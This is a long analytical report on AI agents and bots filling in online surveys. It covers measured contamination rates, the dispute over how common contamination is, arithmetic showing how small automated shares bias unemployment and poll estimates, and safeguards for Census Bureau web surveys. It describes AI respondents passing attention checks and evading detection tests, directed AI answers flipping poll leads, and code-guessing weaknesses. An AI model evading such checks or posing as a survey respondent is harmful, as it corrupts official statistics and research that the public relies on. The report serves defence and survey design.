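The simplest countermeasure is to ask people to answer for themselves. When Xu and Malkin did this with 50 people on Prolific, they found no sign of AI use, but the experiment was too small to show whether asking works. By the same reasoning as for the pilot, finding no cases among 50 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent. They also estimated AI use on Prolific at under 10 percent, so they would have expected fewer than five cases even without the request.

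Larger studies suggest that asking people not to use AI is only partly effective. Rilla and colleagues cite an experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues in which up to 24 percent of crowd workers used a language model after being asked not to. The task was to summarize a text, which is especially tempting to hand to a model, and estimates for the same kind of work without such measures were 33 to 46 percent. Asher and colleagues found their 9 percent despite taking steps to discourage AI use.

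Workers rarely lose pay for using AI in studies that ban it. Sehgal and colleagues confirmed 60 cases in which a worker had used ChatGPT despite an explicit ban on AI and the study's researchers had decided whether to pay. The researchers paid the worker in all 60.

Making it harder to cheat can backfire. When Rilla and colleagues blocked pasting and added bot checks in their main study, 4.7 percent of participants tried to copy or paste, a tenth of the share in the pilot. But several participants who passed every check gave identical nonsensical answers. Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting for one group on MTurk, and data quality got worse.

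An agency would lose nothing by asking residents in its invitation letter to answer the survey themselves. The request probably won't reach the people who would worry the agency most, and the agency has no evidence yet on how households respond to such a request.

### The dispute over how common contamination is

Sean Westwood, whose AI respondent passed nearly every attention check, has since argued that the problem is no longer hypothetical. He and Samuel Frederick examined typing speed and pasting on one platform and presented the results as evidence that AI contamination is "real and substantial". In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) base the same argument on Zhang and colleagues' results, which they interpret as showing that AI bots have penetrated every major platform.

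That claim goes further than the Prolific data support, since they did not differ significantly from the data for people tested in person. Tchernichovski and Jacoby make a better argument about the future when they point out that only cost now protects researchers from agents like the one that escaped Zhang and colleagues' tests. AI prices have been falling quickly, and cheats can learn from every published set of tests what to avoid. The flagged share doesn't include agents that evade the tests, so any measured rate could be too low by an unknown amount. Another study using the same tests could not rule this out.

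Rothschild and colleagues object that Westwood and Frederick did not describe their questionnaire, how they drew their sample or how they analyzed the data, so it is impossible to tell contamination from a flaw in the method. They also see no sign that the pair first used the known ways of discouraging AI help, and argue that an ordinary researcher who did would see a lower rate. Gordon and colleagues argue that the quality of a platform's human participants matters far more than agents do. In their data, differences in that quality between types of platform were several times larger than the effects of agents or chatbot help.

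Estimates of automated responses can mistake people for bots. In 2022 two psychologists, Webb and Tangney, reported that fewer than 3 percent of the responses in their MTurk sample came from people. According to the Association for Psychological Science, later work found serious flaws in that estimate. Webb and Tangney had analyzed raw data, included people who never finished the survey and treated failed attention checks as proof of a bot. Leib Litman of CloudResearch and his colleagues investigated problematic MTurk accounts by showing their owners pictures of things that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, which is called "brinjal" in India. Of the problematic respondents, 96 percent gave the Indian names. When Litman's team invited the holders of suspected bot accounts to video interviews, people turned up, many of whom spoke little English and were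 taking surveys for the money.

In a similar case, Van der Stigchel and colleagues suspected from reaction times that some of their Prolific participants were bots. They later accepted that the data could not establish this, after Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, reanalyzed the data alongside a comparable experiment that people had done offline. Their mistake was to compare the participants with simulated bots but not with people known to be human. Zhang and colleagues did compare theirs with known humans, which is a good reason to take their higher figures seriously.

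Most of the people who play down the problem have money at stake. Prolific paid for Gordon and colleagues' study, and two of its seven authors work there. Litman's company sells access to online participants. Prolific's chief executive, Bradley (2026), uses the study to promote the company in an open letter, *The AI agent debate in online research*. He writes that a good-quality response costs $8.26 on direct panels like Prolific and $74.43 on marketplaces, and he offers customers twice their money back for any response in which an agent is detected.

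The study's findings on agents are less self-serving than they might have been, since they clear nearly all of Prolific's competitors too. Its findings on human quality, which rank direct panels first, are more convenient for the company. The strongest support for the skeptics comes from Sehgal and colleagues, who declare no competing interests and found AI help in 1 percent of responses. But they point out that Prolific's detector for chatbot help only covers open-ended questions, which leaves out about half of the assisted responses they found.

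Both sides have partly conceded the other's point. Westwood told the Association for Psychological Science that the most common fraud probably still comes from people rushing through surveys for the money. Litman said that AI agents could soon become a serious threat. So far, the evidence suggests that careless and dishonest people do more damage to online panels than AI agents do.

### Rates for government surveys

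No statistical agency appears to have published a measured rate of automated responses for a household survey that selects its respondents by address. The nearest government figure comes from an open-link consultation in October 2023, when the UK Department of Health and Social Care asked the public about restrictions on smoking and vaping and received 118,756 responses. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) cites a *Tobacco Control* study by Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, which found that the department had classed 90,835 of these responses, or 76 percent, as coming from bots. The department excluded them when it made its decision.

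Maani and Gilmore could not check how the department identified the bots or find out who had sent them. Without a detection rate or a false-positive rate, nobody can correct the 76 percent figure for misclassified responses. That hardly matters here, because the flagged responses were so alike. All but two of them answered exactly three questions, and over 99.9 percent of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. A simple script would produce this pattern, although the *Guardian* attributed the responses to AI bots. A survey that requires invitation codes would not have been open to this kind of automated response.

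The rates from commercial platforms don't transfer to household surveys either, because they come from people who take surveys for money and depend on how each company screens its members. Household surveys offer less incentive for cheats, but they have no approval ratings or account histories to screen with. An agency also couldn't follow Sehgal and colleagues' recommendation to look for the few heavy users who account for most of the AI help, because no household answers hundreds of times.

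An agency would have to measure its own rate of automated responses, and the size of its pilot would limit the precision of the estimate. Suppose its detection test flags 150 of 10,000 web responses, or 1.5 percent. In an earlier pilot, the test wrongly flagged 10 of 1,000 ordinary residents who filled in the form with an interviewer present, or 1 percent, and caught 80 percent of the AI agents that staff ran through the form. The corrected share is (1.5 − 1.0) / (80 − 1.0), or about 0.6 percent. But 10 false alarms among 1,000 people are compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 0.5 to 1.8 percent, so the automated share could be anywhere from zero to about 1.3 percent.

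The residents in the pilot should include people whom commercial panels lack, especially older people, people who use screen readers, and people who answer with a relative's help. An agency has an advantage over an outside researcher in measuring the detection rate because it issues the invitation codes. It can create codes for addresses that don't exist, have its staff use them to send AI agents through the live survey, and delete those responses before calculating any estimates. It could repeat this every few months with newly popular agents.

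## How far automated responses can move an estimate

An agency that doesn't know what share of its responses is automated can still calculate how much damage a given share would do. Suppose a fraction p of the answers to a yes-or-no question comes from scripted bots or AI agents and the rest comes from people. The estimate mixes the two:

estimate = (1 − p) × human mean + p × automated mean

For a yes-or-no question, the mean is the percentage who answer yes. Subtracting the human mean, which is what the survey would have found without automation, leaves the shift:

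shift = p × (automated mean − human mean)

Like nonresponse bias, the shift in an estimate is a share multiplied by a difference: the automated share of responses times the average difference between automated answers and people's. If 10 percent of responses are automated and differ from people's by 1 point, the estimate moves by 0.1 point. It moves just as far if 0.2 percent are automated and differ by 50 points.

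### An unemployment example

The US unemployment rate was 4.5 percent in November 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Suppose that was the true rate, the CPS already had its web option, and AI agents answered for 0.5 percent of the labor force, reporting 30 percent of those people as unemployed. The estimate would rise by 0.005 × (30 − 4.5), or about 0.13 percentage point, and the published rate would be 4.6 percent.

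Counting respondents gives the same answer. The labor force has 170.5 million people, and the survey has one respondent for every 3,500 of them, or about 48,700. Agents answer for 244 of these respondents and report 73 as unemployed, when the true number would be 11. The 62 extra unemployed respondents represent about 217,000 people, or 0.13 percent of the labor force.

Nobody has measured either the 0.5 percent or the 30 percent in a household survey. A bot that clicked at random through three yes-or-no questions about whether a person has a job, has looked for one and could have started one would report half of people as employed and an eighth as unemployed, an unemployment rate of 20 percent. An agent that reported everyone as employed would give a rate of zero and lower the estimate by about 0.02 percentage points.

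The unemployment rate covers only people in the labor force, so p in the formula has to be the automated share of the people counted there. About 62 percent of American adults are in the labor force. If agents described only 30 percent of people as in the labor force, then agents completing 1 percent of all responses would account for about 0.5 percent of the people counted in it.

When selected households hand their forms to an agent, the human mean should be the mean of what those households would have reported. If their true unemployment rate were 8 percent, the shift in the example would be 0.005 × (30 − 8), or 0.11 percentage point.

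### Why a larger sample doesn't help

The Bureau of Labor Statistics says its monthly estimate of the number of unemployed people has a 90 percent chance of being within about 300,000 of what a full count would find. That margin is 1.645 standard errors, so one standard error is about 182,000 people, or 0.11 percentage point of the labor force. The 0.13-point shift is slightly larger than the standard error but smaller than the 90 percent margin of 0.18 point, so the published rate would not look unusual.

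Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, because chance differences between households tend to cancel out. Quadrupling the sample halves the standard error. The shift caused by automated responses stays the same if their share p stays the same, because there are then four times as many of them, all moving the estimate in the same direction.

| Sample size | Standard error | Shift | Chance that the 90% interval contains the true rate |
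|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.11 | 0.13 | 67% |
| 4 times larger | 0.05 | 0.13 | 23% |
| 16 times larger | 0.03 | 0.13 | Under 1% |

A larger sample therefore makes the published margin, which covers only sampling error, more misleading, since the interval narrows around the wrong number.

The response rate affects how large a monthly change in unemployment must be to count as statistically significant. This matters for the decision to add a web form, since one purpose of the form is to get more responses. *Understanding Statistical Significance in Monthly Unemployment Data* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, compares two months with similar unemployment but different response rates. A monthly change had to reach 0.18 percentage point to be significant when the response rate was 73.7 percent, and 0.21 percentage point when it was 67.4 percent.

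Suppose a web form recovered all of that lost response, and the standard error of the rate fell in the same proportion, from about 0.11 to 0.09 percentage point. A shift of 0.055 point in the estimate would cancel the gain in overall accuracy. If agents reported 30 percent unemployment, they would cause that shift by making up about 0.2 percent of responses.

### Rare conditions

The same share of automated responses distorts a small percentage far more than a large one. In the table below, 2 percent of responses come from bots that answer yes half the time.

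| True share | Reported share | Share of reported cases that are automated |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 2% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 9% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 51% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 91% |

The reported share of the rarest condition is 11 times too high, while the share of the most common is exactly right. Elliott lists topics on which studies have found signs of bogus respondents, including belief in the PizzaGate conspiracy theory, support for political violence and favorable views of Vladimir Putin. In official statistics, figures for uncommon benefits, illnesses and disabilities would be the most vulnerable.

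Automated responses can raise the estimate of a rare condition much more than they can lower it. With a true unemployment rate of 4.5 percent and an automated share of 0.5 percent, the published rate could rise by at most 0.48 percentage points, if every automated response reported unemployment. It could fall by at most 0.02 points, if none did.

### Small groups and weights

For each group an agency publishes figures on, p is the automated share of that group's responses. If agents answer at the same rate in every group, the shift is about the same size in a small group as in the nation, but the small group's larger sampling error makes it harder to detect. In November 2026 the unemployment rate for Asian Americans went from 2.8 to 3.5 percent, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics classed this as little or no change. If agents reported 30 percent unemployment, they could produce the same increase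 by answering for about 2.6 percent of the Asian Americans in the survey's labor force.

Automated responses could also cluster, for example if many students in one building use the same assistant. Suppose a local estimate comes from 400 people in the labor force, of whom 18 are unemployed. If agents answered for 20 of the 400 and reported 6 of those 20 as unemployed, the estimate would rise from 4.5 to about 5.8 percent. The effect on the national rate would be negligible.

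Weighting can increase the error that automated responses cause. Suppose 20 percent of a town's adults are under 30, but only 100 of the 1,000 survey responses give an age under 30, and 10 of those 100 are automated. To match the town's age mix, statisticians give each younger respondent a weight of 2.0 and each older one about 0.89. The automated responses are then 1 percent of the sample but 2 percent of the weighted total. If the true unemployment rate among the young is 10 percent and the rate among the automated responses is 30 percent, the town's estimated rate rises by 0.4 point, twice as much as without weights. The 90 genuine young respondents also lose influence, since each would have had a weight of 2.22 without the automated responses.

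Lies about age or ethnicity have this effect in opt-in panels, but a household survey could have the same problem without anyone lying about age. Young people seldom answer, so those who do have high weights, and they may also be the most likely to have an AI agent fill in the form.

### Changes from month to month

Many users care more about whether unemployment is rising than about its exact level. If p and the agents' answers stay the same, the shift nearly cancels out when months are compared. Errors other than sampling error have little effect on month-to-month changes, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018). But interviewers collected all the data then, and the claim depends on the errors staying about the same size.

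The share of responses that come from agents, p, might rise if a popular browser began offering to fill in forms. The unemployment rate rose by 0.12 point in September 2025, which was not statistically significant because the change needed to reach 0.21 point, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate*. If agents reported 30 percent unemployment, an increase in p from 0.5 to 1.3 percent would produce a change of 0.21 point with no change in the economy. A change of that size would stand out, because only two monthly changes between January 2024 and March 2026 were significant.

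A gradual increase could be more misleading. The St. Louis Fed advises users to look for movements of at least 0.3 point over three months, which are much better evidence of a real trend than a single month's change. This advice is sound for sampling error, but if p rose by 0.4 percentage point a month for three months, the unemployment rate would rise by 0.3 point, and users following the advice would probably mistake the increase for a real trend.

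A change in the agents' answers alone could also move the rate. If p stayed at 0.5 percent but a software update made agents report 10 percent unemployment instead of 30, the published rate would fall by 0.1 percentage point, though automation would look no more common than before.

### When the totals are right but the relationships are wrong

If automated answers match human ones on average, they don't shift the overall estimate, however many there are, but the published breakdowns can still be wrong. Suppose half the labor force has a degree, and the unemployment rate is 3 percent among graduates and 6 percent among everyone else. If agents answer for 10 percent of each group and report 4.5 percent unemployment in both, the overall rate is still right at 4.5 percent, but the estimated rates become 3.15 percent for graduates and 5.85 percent for everyone else.

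| Who answered | Graduates | Everyone else | Overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 3.0% | 6.0% | 4.5% | 3.0 points |
| 10% agents that report 0% of graduates and 9% of others as unemployed | 2.7% | 6.3% | 4.5% | 3.6 points |
| 10% agents that ignore education | 3.15% | 5.85% | 4.5% | 2.7 points |

Agents widen the gap if they exaggerate the link between education and work, and narrow it if they ignore that link. Research on simulated respondents suggests that exaggeration is the more likely error for language models. *Plausible but Not Valid* found that the models' answers to related questions were more strongly correlated than people's and covered too narrow a range. A researcher who used such data to plan a study would expect too large an effect and recruit too few people to detect the real one. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reviews some studies in which language models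 reproduced overall patterns in US political surveys and others in which they misrepresented differences between groups.

Automated responses that vary too little also make a survey look more precise than it is. If 10 percent of responses are automated and all report the average income, the calculated standard error shrinks by about 5 percent, although it should grow by about as much because a tenth of the sample contains no information about real households.

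The closest evidence from a household survey involves dishonest interviewers. In *Characteristics and impact of faked interviews in surveys*, Schräpler and Wagner analyzed interviews that staff had made up for the German Socio-Economic Panel, which follows the same households for years. About 0.5 percent of the raw records were known fakes. These had no effect on averages or percentages, but Schräpler and Wagner warn of possible serious bias in correlations and in regressions, which estimate how one variable changes with another. In an earlier working paper, they said only that such bias could arise in very rare cases.

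These results fit the formula. When p is 0.5 percent, even a 10-point difference between faked and real answers moves a percentage by only 0.05 point. An interviewer who has visited hundreds of homes can probably also invent a fairly typical household. The study covers only the fakes that the survey's staff caught.

Researchers can also remove suspicious responses and see what changes. In *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) did this with four surveys and found that most numerical results stayed about the same, though some figures on participants' backgrounds changed moderately. They identified suspicious responses by reading them and using software that detects AI-written text, so they may have missed some automated responses and removed some human ones. Stable results are therefore only weak evidence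 that the remaining data are clean. NORC reports that in an older study, removing the 11 percent of responses that were fraudulent changed which results were statistically significant.

### How many responses would flip a poll

A few added responses can reverse a small polling lead. Westwood collected seven national polls from the final week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents. He calculated that adding between 10 and 52 AI respondents, all instructed to favor one candidate, would have changed who was leading. Adding 55 to 97 would have pushed the new lead beyond the poll's margin of error.

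The first result is easy to check by hand. A one-point lead among 1,599 people is a lead of 16 people, so 17 added responses for the other candidate reverse it. In the formula, the human mean is +1 point, the automated mean is −100, and the automated share p is 17/1,616, or 1.05 percent. This gives a shift of −1.06 points, enough to reverse the lead. In a poll of average size, reversing a 3.2-point lead would take 52 added responses.

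The second result depends on which margin of error is used. The margin for one candidate's share in a poll of this size is about 2.5 points, and 57 added responses would turn a one-point lead into a deficit of that size. That count is close to the bottom of Westwood's range, which suggests that he used this margin. The margin for the gap between two candidates is about twice as large, and exceeding it would take about 100 added responses. Changing which candidate leads is as easy as he says, but producing a statistically significant lead is harder.

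Averaging many polls offers limited protection because it cancels chance errors between polls but not a push in one direction. Westwood simulated a series of ten polls of 1,500 people in which an operator added responses to only five. Fewer than 30 in each were enough to turn a narrow lead into a near tie. Thirty responses move the lead in one poll by about 2 points, which doesn't make that poll look out of line, and therefore move the ten-poll average by about 1 point.

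In Westwood's experiments, a pro-Republican instruction raised the Republican candidate's share among AI respondents from 38.3 to 97.3 percent, while the share who called themselves Republicans changed by less than two points. Weighting a poll by party would therefore not remove the effect. But getting enough AI respondents into the poll would still be hard. If a pollster chose respondents at random from a panel of 100,000 accounts, an attacker would need about 1,000 of those accounts to supply 1 percent of the respondents.

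Even when nobody instructed the AI respondents to favor a party, they preferred the Democratic candidate by 18 points, 56.3 to 38.3 percent. If they made up 5 percent of a poll whose human respondents were evenly split, the Democrat would appear to lead by 0.9 point.

### What an agency could notice in the totals

| Kind of contamination | Automated mean | Effect on totals | Visible in the totals? |
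|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Equal shares for each answer | Rare answers rise together | Often, if p is more than about 1% |
| Imitative | Close to the human mean | Little or none | No |
| Directed | Whatever the operator wants | One figure moves and others stay put | Only if the shift is large or another source contradicts it |

Random answers are the easiest to notice because they inflate the reported rates of many unrelated rare conditions at once. An agency that saw reported disability, military service and workers' compensation all rise in the same month, only among web respondents, would have good reason to suspect bots. People who choose to respond online might differ from other respondents, but that wouldn't explain a sudden rise.

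Automated answers that imitate real ones leave the totals almost unchanged, so they do the least harm to a headline figure and are the hardest to find. An agency might notice them by checking whether relationships, such as the gap in unemployment between education groups, differ between web and interviewer responses. But a model that copied those relationships well would pass this check.

Directed answers can do the most damage per response. In the CPS, about 50 responses are enough to raise the unemployment rate by 0.1 point. Lowering it from 4.5 to 4.4 percent would take about 1,080 false responses reporting someone as employed, because 95.5 percent of the people they replaced would have been employed anyway. Making the economy look better would therefore take over 20 times as many responses as making it look worse, unless the attacker could target households with unemployed members.

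The survey is becoming less able to detect such a shift. According to GAO, the Bureau of Labor Statistics used to require enough precision for a change of 0.2 percentage point in the unemployment rate to be statistically significant, but in April 2025 it relaxed the requirement to 0.3 point. GAO also heard that some financial traders act on small changes in unemployment. A false change of 0.1 point could therefore influence them even though the agency couldn't distinguish it from chance.

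## Controlling who can answer

A few dozen false responses can change an official figure without being noticeable in its totals, so an agency does best to keep them out. Household surveys already have several safeguards at the point of entry. Agencies designed most of them to ensure that each selected home answers once. They work far better against outsiders than against a household that has an AI agent fill in its own form.

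| Safeguard | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by address | Volunteers | Anyone inside a selected home | People whose homes are not on the list |
| Posted invitation code | Guessing, if codes are long and random | Stolen or shared letters | Households that lose the letter |
| One response per code | Repeat entries | A thief who answers first | Genuine households locked out |
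| First interview in person | Invented households | Whoever fills in later months | Interviewers' time, and homes that turn them away |
| Login with known contact details | Most stolen letters | An AI assistant that reads the household's email | People without email, and more personal data to protect |
| Identity check | People posing as someone else | A real person who uses an agent | Dropouts and privacy |
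| One small payment per home | Mass entry for money | A household that wants the payment without the work | Little |

### The 2026 field test

The Census Bureau scheduled its second field test of a CPS web questionnaire for the summer of 2026. The Bureau's *Supporting Statement A*, part of its application to run the test, describes two groups. The first has 10,000 cases that can answer through an interviewer or on the web. The second has 8,000 cases that the Bureau contacts only once and that can answer only on the web.

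In the first group, an interviewer conducts the first interview in person. Most households then answer for up to three more months through a mix of web forms and interviews. The Census Bureau's *Supporting Statement B* explains that the 8,000 web-only cases come from retired sample, meaning addresses that have finished their time in the CPS. The Bureau wants to compare the web answers from these addresses with the answers interviewers collected.

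Little is public about how the first test went. The Census Bureau calls it a successful proof of concept that a web form could work within the CPS, but gives no response rate. Before the test, the Bureau expected about 60 percent of eligible households to respond. For 2026 it expected 40 to 60 percent. The change may reflect what happened in 2025, or just the 8,000 households that get no interviewer follow-up.

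The 2026 test is meant to show how many households answer online, when they do so, what kinds of household they are, whether they keep answering each month, and whether reminders and gift cards help. None of these goals concerns who or what fills in the form, and neither statement mentions bots, AI agents or fraud. The Bureau also expects the test to be too small for a full statistical comparison of answers collected online and by interviewers.

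Both groups have dealt with interviewers before, or do so in the first month. The test therefore can't show what happens when a household that has never dealt with the CPS receives a letter with a code, which is how an online-first survey such as Britain's begins.

### Posted codes

*Respondent Validation for Non-ID Processing in the 2020 Decennial Census* (2015), a report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, traces the invitation code to the 1970 census. In 1960 the Census Bureau mailed forms to homes, but the law still required interviewers to collect them at the door. Congress dropped that requirement in 1964. Starting in 1970, people could mail their forms back, so the Bureau printed a number on each form that linked it to an address.

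A code is only useful if it is hard to guess. JASON recommended making valid codes a small, random subset of all possible codes. In its example for the census, a billion valid codes are scattered among 10 trillion 13-digit numbers, so one guess in 10,000 would succeed. In a survey of 60,000 households with codes of the same length, only about one guess in 170 million would succeed.

If access codes had eight digits, about one guess in 1,700 would work, and a script that tried 100,000 numbers would find about 60 valid codes. That would be enough to change the published US unemployment rate. A limit on failed attempts would stop such a script even if the codes were short. Issuing codes in numerical order would be worse than using short ones, because anyone who received one letter could work out the other codes.

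JASON also suggested putting the code in the letter's QR code so that people don't have to type it. This removes typing errors and probably raises the response rate a little, but it doesn't keep out AI agents, which can read a photograph of the letter as easily as a phone can.

Empty homes are a less obvious weakness of mailing codes. The Bureau expects about 10 percent of the addresses in the field test to be ineligible, because nobody usually lives there or because the address isn't a home. If an agency mailed codes to such a sample, whoever picked up the mail at those addresses could answer. A landlord with several vacant apartments might hold several codes. An interviewer who visited first would find the apartments empty.

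### One response per code

If the web form accepts only one response per code, nobody can use a stolen code twice, but a thief may still use it before the resident does. If the household then finds its code already used and gives up, the agency loses a genuine response as well as gaining a false one.

JASON regards two responses for the same address as one of the best signs of organized fraud, because an outsider seldom knows which homes are empty or won't respond. To use this sign, an agency has to record the second attempt and offer the household another way to answer, such as by phone.

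The chance that a stolen code causes a clash depends on the response rate. Suppose someone steals 50 letters at random and uses every code before the residents do. At the CPS response rate of about 66 percent, roughly 33 of the households would later try to answer and find their codes used. At the 25 percent rate of Britain's Labour Force Survey, only 12 or 13 would. If only five codes were stolen, the chance of no clash would be under 1 percent at the CPS rate and 24 percent at the Labour Force Survey rate. Falling response rates therefore make theft harder to notice, although 50 thefts would still be easy to detect.

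There is no clash if the resident hands the code to an agent, because only one response ever arrives.

### An interviewer first

The Bureau starts the field test with an interviewer "to establish legitimacy and rapport" before it asks people to use the web. It also expects better answers, because the interviewer can explain the survey and help with complicated cases. The first interview is probably also the design's strongest protection against false responses, though the Bureau doesn't present it that way. The interviewer learns that the home is occupied and who lives there, so a stranger who later obtained the code would have to describe the same people.

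The Bureau expected to spend $110 million collecting CPS data in fiscal year 2026. With about 60,000 eligible households a month, that is roughly $150 per household per month.

One purpose of the web form is to reach people who refuse interviews, and the arrangement also works against this. In the main group of the field test, a household normally has to complete one interview before it can answer online. Letting households go straight to the web would reach more reluctant people, but the agency would know less about who was answering.

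A first interview also can't ensure that a person answers in the second month. If Ms. Jenkins talks to an interviewer in January and gives the February form to an AI agent, the agency's record of talking to a real family makes the February answers look more trustworthy than they are.

### Email, text messages and the Pulse Survey

After the first month, the agency can contact people through details they have already given. The Bureau's draft letter for the 2026 test asks returning households to log in with their email address or phone number, so a thief couldn't log in with the letter alone. But relatives, neighbors and marketing companies often know those details. The login would be much stronger if the site also sent a one-time code to that phone or email address.

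Email invitations make it easier for an AI assistant to answer a survey in a household's place. Some people let an assistant read and act on their messages, and it could follow the link, complete the questionnaire and collect the gift card, perhaps without its owner noticing. With a paper letter, a person at least has to pick it up and decide what to do with it.

The Census Bureau's Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey already depends on these methods. Its panel members answer questions online about once a month, on subjects such as food, transportation and employment. According to the Bureau's *Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey (HTOPS)*, it chose more than 75,000 addresses at random, and only people at those addresses can join.

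The Census Bureau's *Initial Panel Invitation*, a set of letters and scripts for the survey, shows how enrollment works. A selected home gets a letter with a web link, a PIN, a QR code and $2 in cash. The resident enters the PIN, completes an enrollment questionnaire and receives $10. For up to three years, the member then gets a monthly invitation by email or text with a PIN and a link, and normally earns $5 per survey. People can also answer by phone.

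Unlike the CPS field test, the Pulse Survey doesn't require anyone to meet an interviewer. Staff do phone some homes that haven't answered, but the script for these calls is lax about the PIN. The caller reads out the address and asks whether it is correct. If the resident can't find the PIN, the caller says that's okay and asks instead for the mailing address, which the resident has just heard. The voicemail script includes both the address and the PIN.

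This makes sense if the PIN is meant to link answers to an address and the main worry is low response, but it makes the PIN a poor password. The loophole is small as long as the Bureau makes the calls itself, because an impostor would have to be the one who picks up the phone. It would be larger if anyone could call in and answer the survey by giving the address of a selected home.

The Census Bureau's genuine text messages can look like scams. One reminder opens with "Official Census Bureau Request" and then gives a PIN and a link. The Bureau has a web page where people can check that a survey is genuine, but a cautious person may delete the message without checking.

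### Payments that don't reward mass entry

Fraud for money depends on collecting the same payment many times. Pew's hypothetical fraudster earned $30,000 a month on opt-in panels with five AI accounts. The Pulse Survey pays $5 a month per membership, so to earn that much from it, they would need to control 6,000 memberships, about one for every 12 homes the Bureau invited.

The University of Toronto's *Guidance for Mitigating Fraud and Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Research* offers advice for researchers who have no address list. It recommends against automatic payment, so that researchers can check the responses first. It also suggests not mentioning payment in advertisements, offering gift cards that work only in one country, and replacing guaranteed payments with a prize draw.

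A prize draw reduces the average payout for a false entry compared with a guaranteed payment. If 100 of the 1,000 entries in a draw for one $500 prize are false, together they earn $50 on average. At a guaranteed $10 each, they would earn $1,000. However, honest people may also find a small chance of winning less attractive.

Much of this advice is unnecessary when a survey selects its sample by address, but checking before paying would also suit a household survey. The Toronto guide also strongly recommends collecting payment details in a separate form, because some bots skip the questionnaire and try to claim the payment directly. A household survey could only partly separate the two, since it has to know which address has earned a payment.

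The CPS field test offers $15 and $25 digital gift cards to households that answer on the web by a deadline. The Bureau varies the amount to see how it affects the number and timing of responses. A professional cheat would gain little, since 50 stolen codes would earn at most $1,250 a round.

The offer gives a selected household a much better reason to use an agent. The form takes about ten minutes, so a $25 card pays $150 an hour, and an agent would cut the household's time to a minute or two. The card is also available only to people who answer on the web, where nobody sees or hears them. The deadline encourages people to answer quickly, and a parent in a hurry is less likely to ask a teenager how many hours she worked.

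Money sent in advance doesn't give people a reason to invent answers. In the Pulse Survey, for example, the household keeps the $2 in the letter whether or not anyone responds. But the agency also gives money to many people who never respond.

How an agency delivers payments can also act as a check on who responds. The Pulse Survey has mailed the enrollment payment to the member's home, where an outsider would have trouble collecting it. In January 2025 the Bureau switched the monthly payments to emailed gift cards to get members their money sooner, but an emailed card can go to anyone with an email address.

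### The 2020 census, which accepted forms without a code

A sample survey can turn away anyone without a code, but a census has to count everyone, including people who never received a letter or threw it away. For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau let people answer online or by phone without a code, and advertised that they could answer anywhere and at any time.

The Census Bureau's *2020 Census Operational Plan* (2018) allowed for 3.75 million to 15 million responses without a code. The later forecast was about 9 million. According to GAO's *2020 Census* (2021), the Bureau received more than 17 million, which it attributed to a longer response period during the pandemic and its publicity campaign.

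Without a code, the Bureau had to work out which home each form described. Its plan had these steps:

1. The web form put the address into a standard format and asked the respondent to confirm it.
2. Software looked for the address in the Master Address File while the person was still answering.
3. If it found no match, the software tried to complete the address from government and commercial records, and searched again.
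4. Clerks worked on the remaining cases by hand and sometimes phoned the respondent.
5. Office staff used aerial images and local government records to check whether an unmatched address existed.
6. Enumerators visited the addresses that nobody could settle from an office.

The Bureau had also tried asking people to mark their home on a map. Only about a third did so accurately in a 2015 test and about a quarter in 2016, so it dropped the idea.

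In the end, 97 percent of the addresses that people gave without a code matched the Bureau's list. About half a million didn't, and these could be new homes, typing errors or made-up addresses. GAO concluded that the Bureau could validate these responses effectively. That is true of the addresses, but a match shows only that the home exists, so anyone could have entered a neighbor's address and invented a family.

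JASON separated evidence about where a respondent lives from evidence about who the respondent is. A posted code is good evidence of where someone lives because a mail carrier delivered it to a known address. Tax records that link a name to an address are evidence of identity, but they show only that the form describes real people, not that those people sent it.

A response is also more likely to be honest if no one else has responded for the same address by the end of the census, which is good evidence in its favor. By mid-August 2020, 63.4 percent of households had responded for themselves, so someone who had sent 1,000 false forms for randomly chosen homes would have clashed with about 630 genuine responses. An AI agent could make the invented families more believable, but it would not help the sender identify which homes had already answered.

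Most duplicates are innocent, however. GAO's *2020 Census* (December 2019), a report on data quality, notes that the Bureau received about 14 million extra responses in 2010, when there was no general option to answer online. One person might mail in the form while another household member talked to an enumerator. To decide whom to count at such an address, the Bureau uses a program called the Primary Selection Algorithm, which considers the results of fraud checks. The Bureau keeps the program's details secret so that nobody can design a response that it will select.

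Even a small number of false responses can matter. After the 2000 census, Utah fell 80 people short of an extra seat in the House of Representatives. JASON still expected false forms without codes to play only a small role in 2020 if the Bureau prepared properly. It recommended that teams posing as attackers try to defeat the safeguards in every test before the census. The CPS field test would be a good place to do the same with AI agents.

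GAO's *2020 Census* (May 2019) found that the Census Bureau's preparations for fraud were incomplete less than a year before the count. The Bureau had set up a group to detect fraud and planned to have software rate every response as low, medium or high risk. Staff would review medium-risk responses and then count them or send them for follow-up. But the Bureau had not decided which scores belonged in each category, so it had no stated limit on how much fraud it would accept. Its strategy also had no plan for referring suspected fraud to the Commerce Department's inspector general, who could investigate it.

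Officials expected to set the thresholds by August 2019, and the department agreed with GAO's recommendations. GAO reviewed whether the Bureau had adopted standard anti-fraud practices but did not assess how well they would work. When the Bureau doubted a response, it planned to send an enumerator to collect the answers again. Survey teams could do the same, but at about $150 per household they would want to be selective.

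### What the 2026 Census Test leaves out

The Bureau has two major field tests planned before the 2030 census, and it has sharply cut back the first. GAO's *2030 Census* (2026) reports that the 2026 test went from six sites to two, Huntsville in Alabama and Spartanburg in South Carolina. The Bureau also reduced or dropped 10 of the 19 activities it had planned. The remaining priorities are using postal workers to count people in person and improving the equipment, staffing and training of field workers, neither of which concerns who submits a web form.

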